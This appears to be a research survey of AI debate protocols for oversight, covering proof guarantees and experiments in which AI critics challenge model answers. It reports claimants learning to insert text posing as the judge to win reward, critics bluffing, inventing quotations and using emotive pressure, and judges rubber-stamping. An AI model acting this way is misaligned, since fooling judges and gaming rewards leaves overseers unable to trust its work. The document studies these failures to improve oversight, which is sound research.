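The protocol mainly saves work for the debaters. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge would rule on only one leaf, but the claimant would have to write out all 970,299. Under this protocol, the claimant answers at most about 87,000 subclaims in total across 293 sampled debates of three levels each.

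Developers can allow more sensitive arguments if they run more debates. With a limit of 10 instead of 4, the honest claimant with 55 supporting papers would pass. But the guaranteed chance over three levels would fall to 1 in 1,000, and reaching 99% would take about 4,600 debates.

Rejecting the answer after one loss also assumes that the judge always agrees with a correct claimant. Suppose the judge disagrees with a correct answer at random 1% of the time. An honest claimant would then win all 293 debates only about 5% of the time. Developers could tolerate some losses, but they would then have to distinguish an honest claimant that loses 1% of its debates from a liar that loses perhaps only 2.5%. Doing so reliably would take well over a thousand debates.

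### How the guarantees differ from those of 2025

Li and colleagues prove two theorems.

- **Completeness:** An honest claimant with a correct answer wins every debate, whatever the challenger does. This requires an argument tree in which every split is within the limit on ρ. The claimant must be able to produce the splits and correctly answer every subclaim in them.
- **Soundness:** If the claimant's answer is wrong, a challenger who follows the protocol wins with probability at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>, whatever the claimant does.

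Prover-estimator debate covers the same class of arguments, but its guarantees are weaker in several ways:

| | Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Li and colleagues' protocol (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the subclaim | the claimant | the challenger |
| What soundness covers | the average over many questions | each question separately |
| The challenger's best strategy | depends on the claimant's | the same against every claimant |
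| Correct but overly sensitive argument | may earn no reward | loses at step 3 |

Under the new protocol, every wrong answer has at least a ρ<sup>−*d*</sup> chance of losing, so a claimant can't escape by lying only rarely.

Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg equilibrium. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training much more stable and tractable, but they did not train any models to test this. Their expectation is plausible because the challenger doesn't have to keep relearning its strategy as the claimant changes.

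Honesty is the claimant's dominant strategy only when a suitable argument exists. The claimant with 55 supporting papers and a limit of 4 is certain to lose by telling the truth. But it could exaggerate and say it has 66 papers, which adds 11 lies. In a single one-level debate, the challenger would pick one of those lies only one time in six. Repeating the debate would usually expose the exaggeration, even though the claim itself is true.

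The new challenger also avoids the enormous table of probabilities that the 2025 proof requires, but its linear program can be large too. The program has a constraint for every sensitive block, and the 66 papers have about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> groups of 17. Symmetry makes the program solvable by hand for a majority vote, but it might not be for an irregular rule with as many subclaims.

### Why no challenger can do much better

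Li and colleagues also prove that, if human judgement is a black box, no protocol can check such an argument with many fewer than ρ<sup>*d*</sup> human judgements.

Their proof treats the judge and an honest challenger as a single checker. The checker sees the whole argument tree, can talk to the claimant, and can ask for human judgements on *m* leaves, choosing each leaf after seeing the earlier answers. If ρ is at least some fixed number at every split, then for any such checker, another possible set of human answers reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting the argument by at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

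Suppose a checker picks one of the 66 papers in the example, with any odds. The average group of 17 papers has a 17 in 66 chance of containing the pick, so some group has at most that chance. If a human would reject exactly the papers in that group, the conclusion is false, but the checker will probably pick a paper the human would accept. When each paper has its own subclaims, the same reasoning applies inside each of the 17, and each further level divides the checker's chance of finding a flaw by ρ again.

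A checker that is right at least 99% of the time, whichever set of answers is the real one, therefore needs at least 0.98 × ρ<sup>*d*</sup> judgements, which is 63 for ρ = 4 and *d* = 3. The protocol uses 293, so there is some room for improvement, but the number of judgements must still grow as ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. Li and colleagues call their protocol "instance-optimal" because the bound applies to every argument tree, not just the hardest ones. They note that the earlier theory of Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan gives a bound of the same size.

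The judge has far less to read if the challenger can find the error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and counts the bits the judge has to read. If one debater writes out a computation of about a million operations and the other names a wrong one, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the operation and three to check it. The number of bits needed to identify the operation grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. These debaters find the error without human help, whereas Li and colleagues' bound also counts the human judgements that the challenger needs for its search.

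### The assumption about human judgement

Treating human judgement as a black box means that a checker can get a person's answer to a question but has no information about how the person reached it. The proof can then change the answers to some leaves without changing any of the others.

Real judgements are often connected. If 20 of the 66 papers rely on the same faulty survey, a person who rejects one of them will probably reject the rest. A challenger who knows about the survey can go straight to those papers, so the bound doesn't apply to that challenger. The proof also requires a different question at every leaf, because if the questions were all the same, one answer would settle them all.

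Factoring shows how much such connections can help. The remainder test can show that 8,633 isn't prime without finding a factor, because arithmetic links all the possible divisions to one another. A checker that could only look up the result of each division separately would have to keep looking until it found a factor.

Li and colleagues conclude that debate theory has to relax the black-box assumption to make further progress. Computer scientists have done this very successfully for ordinary programs by translating them into algebra. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to work for people, because it would more or less require reading the code that produces human judgement.

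Chen and colleagues consider a weaker kind of structure, in which the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula whose graph can't bend very often. Their verifier then has to look up only one answer. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once, so somebody who gives the wrong line will be wrong at almost every point, and a random check will probably expose the error.

That method works for a database because we can extend a database to a polynomial by filling in values between the entries. It has no obvious equivalent for human judgement, because nobody can ask a person for the value halfway between two questions. Chen and colleagues present the method as a first step towards handling answers that a simple machine-learning model could learn to predict.

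### What the challenger still has to know

The challenger has to know the combination rule and the claimant's answers, and be able to solve the linear program. It doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true, or even whether the original claim is false. By contrast, the 2018 proof by Irving and colleagues works only if the challenger can tell which subclaims are wrong.

The claimant may know the odds but must not be able to predict the draw. A liar who knew the challenger would pick the twelfth paper could tell the truth about that paper and lie about 17 others.

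The honest challenger's task is so mechanical that an ordinary program could do it, so developers would not need a second AI system as capable as the first, which is one of the assumptions that Chen and colleagues consider unrealistic. But such a program would not use anything a capable challenger might know. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could overcome the ρ<sup>*d*</sup> barrier by using a challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the claimant.

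A challenger that suspects a particular subclaim can already choose to dispute it, because an honest claimant wins whichever subclaim the challenger picks. For example, the challenger could follow its own judgement in half of the debates and the computed odds in the other half. Doubling the number of debates would then preserve the 99% guarantee even if all its suspicions were wrong.

The claimant needs to know much more than the challenger. It must know the answer to every subclaim and have an argument redundant enough to hold despite some errors. Many correct mathematical proofs don't have that redundancy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep debate for subclaims that depend on uncertain evidence.

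Someone also has to confirm that the combination rule is sound. If it isn't, a claim can be false even when all its subclaims are true, and the opponent then has no false subclaim to dispute.

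## Do AI challengers find the false part in practice?

Nobody yet knows how often an AI challenger picks a false subclaim, because almost no experiment with language models has had one choose which subclaim to dispute. The opponent is usually a critic that reads a whole answer and can object to any part of it, and the debate does not recurse.

### A recursive debate between small models

Guan and Hou's experiment is recursive, but it uses the rules of prover-estimator debate, so the claimant picks the subclaim and the challenger only gives probabilities. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. A stronger model stood in for the human judge, checking the final subclaim several times and taking the majority verdict.

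Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The stronger model also labelled subclaims as true or false, and the challenger's penalty was the squared difference between the probability it gave and the label. An answer of 50% would always result in a penalty of 0.25. The claimant was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for exposing subclaims that the challenger had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers. It was updated once for every five challenger updates.

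Neither debater learned much. The challenger's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the claimant's average reward was mostly negative. The claimant's behaviour barely changed from the untrained model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the challenger put every probability near 50% even though it could read the passage.

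Guan and Hou blame the failures on a mismatch between incentives and optimization, meaning that gradient-based training can fail to reach the strategy that is best in theory. They say each failure made the others worse. Incoherent splits produced unreliable verdicts at the leaves, so the challenger learned from noisy labels. The challenger's erratic probabilities gave the claimant no consistent pattern to exploit.

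The paper calls the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but it also lists model size among its limitations, and a model that can't split a reading question sensibly can't really test a protocol that depends on splitting. The abstract mentions degenerate strategies that exploit the challenger, but the claimant barely changed during training, so it can't have learned much exploitation. The experiment also included no arguments built with hidden flaws, so it provides little evidence about obfuscation.

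Guan and Hou also describe a baseline that uses ordinary recursive debate, in which the challenger picks the subclaim, but they report no results for it.

### Does a stronger critic help?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied critics that responded to whole answers, without recursion. To avoid the cost of training, it used best-of-N selection, sampling many outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the chance that each solution was right. The group imitated a trained critic by keeping the most damaging of ten critiques, and an untrained critic by picking one at random. The main experiments covered 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs.

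On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's rating alone lowered accuracy because it favoured solutions that fooled the judge. Adding a critic removed this effect. But the strongest of ten critiques did about as well as a random one, with differences within the margin of error.

One programming question asked for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network with *N* arms of length *M*. The submitted program used the formula *N* × *M* × (*NM* + *N* − 1). In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, including two arms of length one, and decided that the formula "accidentally" gave the right answer each time. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a strong critique, the critic tried the same two arms and said that the correct answer was 4, not the 6 that the formula gives. The judge's estimate then fell to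 zero.

The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The strong critique found a case where the formula fails but gave a wrong figure for it, and the judge accepted that figure.

In the second question, even the best critique included no input that made the program fail. The critic correctly pointed out that the program's search method is reliable only if costs fall steadily and then rise, but reported that the program gave the right answer on both inputs the critic tried. In a recursive debate, the critic could have disputed the subclaim that the search always finds the lowest cost, and the claimant would have had to defend it.

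Sonnet also wrote its critiques without hidden reasoning. It often raised and withdrew several objections before settling on one, which made the judge suspicious of the last objection even when it was right.

The finding about fixed critics may not hold under heavier training. In preliminary tests for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, when the critic did not train alongside the claimant, results were similar to or worse than those with no critic. Choosing among ten samples may not optimize the claimant enough to get past a fixed critic.

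### What critics learn when winning pays

In that study, a team at Google DeepMind trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The critic attacks the whole solution in one message, and the debate does not recurse. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The claimant's reward is the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining fraction.

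With the judge alone, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the claimant learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained remarks written as if by the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and training on correct answers.

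The critic mainly learned to point out steps that the claimant had skipped or not justified, and to quibble over the wording of the problem. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

The published transcripts include a correct objection and a mistaken one. In the first, the claimant had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. Its answer was about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic pointed out that the answer relied on a value that no three positive numbers can produce, and the judge agreed. In the second, the claimant had correctly found both solutions to a problem about logarithms. The critic accused it of mishandling a special case, but the judge checked the algebra and rejected the objection.

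The judge was easier to fool when the team weakened it by stopping it from reasoning at length. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, made up quotations from the solution, and falsely accused the claimant of misreading the problem. Its valid objections were nearly all about copying mistakes. Even with the standard judge, a critic with no word limit won almost every debate, so the team capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. The cap kept bluffing from becoming the critic's main strategy, but it leaves little room to explain a subtle error.

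The team defends some of this behaviour by comparing the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are. They mostly don't mind if the critic lies, because they discard the critiques after training and keep only the claimant's first answer. But they admit that the critic fell short even of this ideal, because it used capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against a "catastrophic" flaw. In a recursive debate, an invented objection should fail at the leaf, provided the judge there can resist the same tactics.

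The critic also stopped improving before the claimant did. The team matched debaters saved at different points in training against each other and found clear gains for the critic only in about the first quarter of training, and for the claimant only in about the first 40%. The team also trained critics with the correct answers available. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do it well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. The model could therefore tell right solutions from wrong ones much more easily than it could convince the judge.

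Some of this difficulty comes from judging whole answers. A solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right number, so the judge can't rule for the critic just because it sees a false step, and it may have to solve the problem itself. In recursive debate, by contrast, a false step that reaches the judge decides the debate. The team also tried having the claimant number its steps, with no critic, and accuracy peaked lower than without the numbering. But the judge still had to check every step in that test, because there was no opponent to pick one.

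A concurrent project discussed in the DeepMind paper reached higher accuracy, but its critic exploited the judge more severely. The project trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on an easier set of mathematics problems, again with a critic that addressed whole solutions. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected an increasing number of correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution in the first and denounced it in the second. The solutions kept improving anyway, apparently because good solutions still fared better than bad ones.

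### When the critic knows no more than the judge

Critics behave quite differently when they are free to agree. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests critics that can support or oppose a whole solution, without splitting it into subclaims and without training. When these critics were wrong, they had mostly endorsed bad solutions rather than invented faults in good ones.

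*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics to the original tests on code and logic puzzles. The table shows the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights its verdicts on correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last column shows the score when the judge also sees one critique.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and critique |
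|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 |
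| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The paper reports five successes out of eight, but it compares debate with a format in which the claimant also defends its solution at length. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw the solution alone, 0.682 after reading the claimant's defence, and 0.746 after a full debate, so the critic there mostly reversed the drop caused by the defence.

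In the original five pairings, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. When a model as large as the debaters replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge on the code tasks, the gain from a full debate over the claimant's defence alone fell from 14 percentage points to about 3.

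Judges also tended to accept the critic's mistakes. With Qwen3.5-122B as the critic, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because the questions critics get wrong are harder. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that the judge is often "just rubber stamping".

Exchanges between the debaters after the first critique added nothing measurable. An earlier experiment, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found something similar. The judge was right about 77% of the time when neither debater could see the other's arguments, and about as often when they could. Either the debaters weren't really refuting each other, or the refutations didn't help the judge.

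A reader with experience of earlier debate experiments objected that a critic free to agree is "just a scaffolded grader", since nobody is trying to win. The authors agreed that their debates weren't adversarial. We therefore can't assume that the rate of invented errors would stay low under training that rewards winning, and it didn't stay low in the DeepMind experiment.

Judges can also limit what a good challenger achieves. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about unfamiliar technologies, one assigned the true answer and the other a false one. The debaters had no subclaims to choose from. People picked the true answer 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, so they still chose the false answer more than 40% of the time after a copy of the same model had argued against it.

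### Naming the first false step

The closest measurement of how well AI models find a flaw comes from research on monitoring AI reasoning, not from debate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 237 solutions to hard physics questions, each solution written in numbered steps. The models had to say whether a solution contained an error and name the first false step. They saw the whole solution, and nobody defended it. The errors were ones leading models had made, not ones the experimenters planted.

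When the models weren't given the correct answer, their balanced accuracy averaged 64%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, so guessing gives 50%. When they were given the answer, it rose to 80%, but mostly because they could tell which conclusions were wrong. Knowing the answer didn't detectably help on the 24 solutions that reached it through faulty reasoning.

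Yeadon and colleagues then took sound solutions and told the models, falsely, that a different answer was correct. The share of these solutions that the models flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model placed the supposed error at a step inside the reasoning. A challenger convinced that a claim is false may likewise name a particular step with confidence simply because it expects one to be wrong.

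Even experts often disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. The researchers had physicists label many of the solutions and had two AI models label all of them through a separate debate. When both groups named a step, they named the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. An experiment that scores challengers on natural arguments would have the same uncertainty about which step is wrong.

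### The missing measurement

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to report how often an AI challenger, asked to choose among subclaims, picks a false one. Arcadia Alignment names protocols that split problems into subclaims as a direction for future work. *CoEvo* (2026), a method for training a model on causal reasoning, includes debates about single steps, but a program finds the disputed step by looking for incompatible assertions in different chains of reasoning. The challenger never has to find the flaw and only proposes a test to settle the dispute.

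The missing experiment would need claims with known answers at every level, such as counts or the results of running a program. Each time the claimant defended a false claim, the experimenters would record which subclaim the challenger picked, and they would compare these picks with random ones.

Suppose every claim splits into four parts, exactly one of which is false. A challenger that picks at random finds the false part 25% of the time and reaches a false leaf after three levels in 1.6% of debates. A challenger that picks correctly 70% of the time at each level reaches one in 34% of debates. Distinguishing a 30% success rate from the 25% expected by chance would take about 600 splits, which is few by the standards of these studies.

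The claimant should be as capable as the challenger and be rewarded for hiding the flaw, since a challenger that finds careless mistakes may still miss deliberate ones. The test should also include splits where finding the flaw is infeasible, such as intervals that might contain a factor of a huge number. The challenger's success rate on these splits should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the challenger is getting the answer from some accidental clue.

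The test should also include true claims, to show whether the challenger concedes, gives low confidence or invents an error. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) already does something similar with engineering solutions, separately scoring how well models detect a planted error, how well they locate the first wrong step and how often they raise false alarms on clean solutions. A debate version would also need to score whether the judge rules correctly once the challenger has reached a false leaf.
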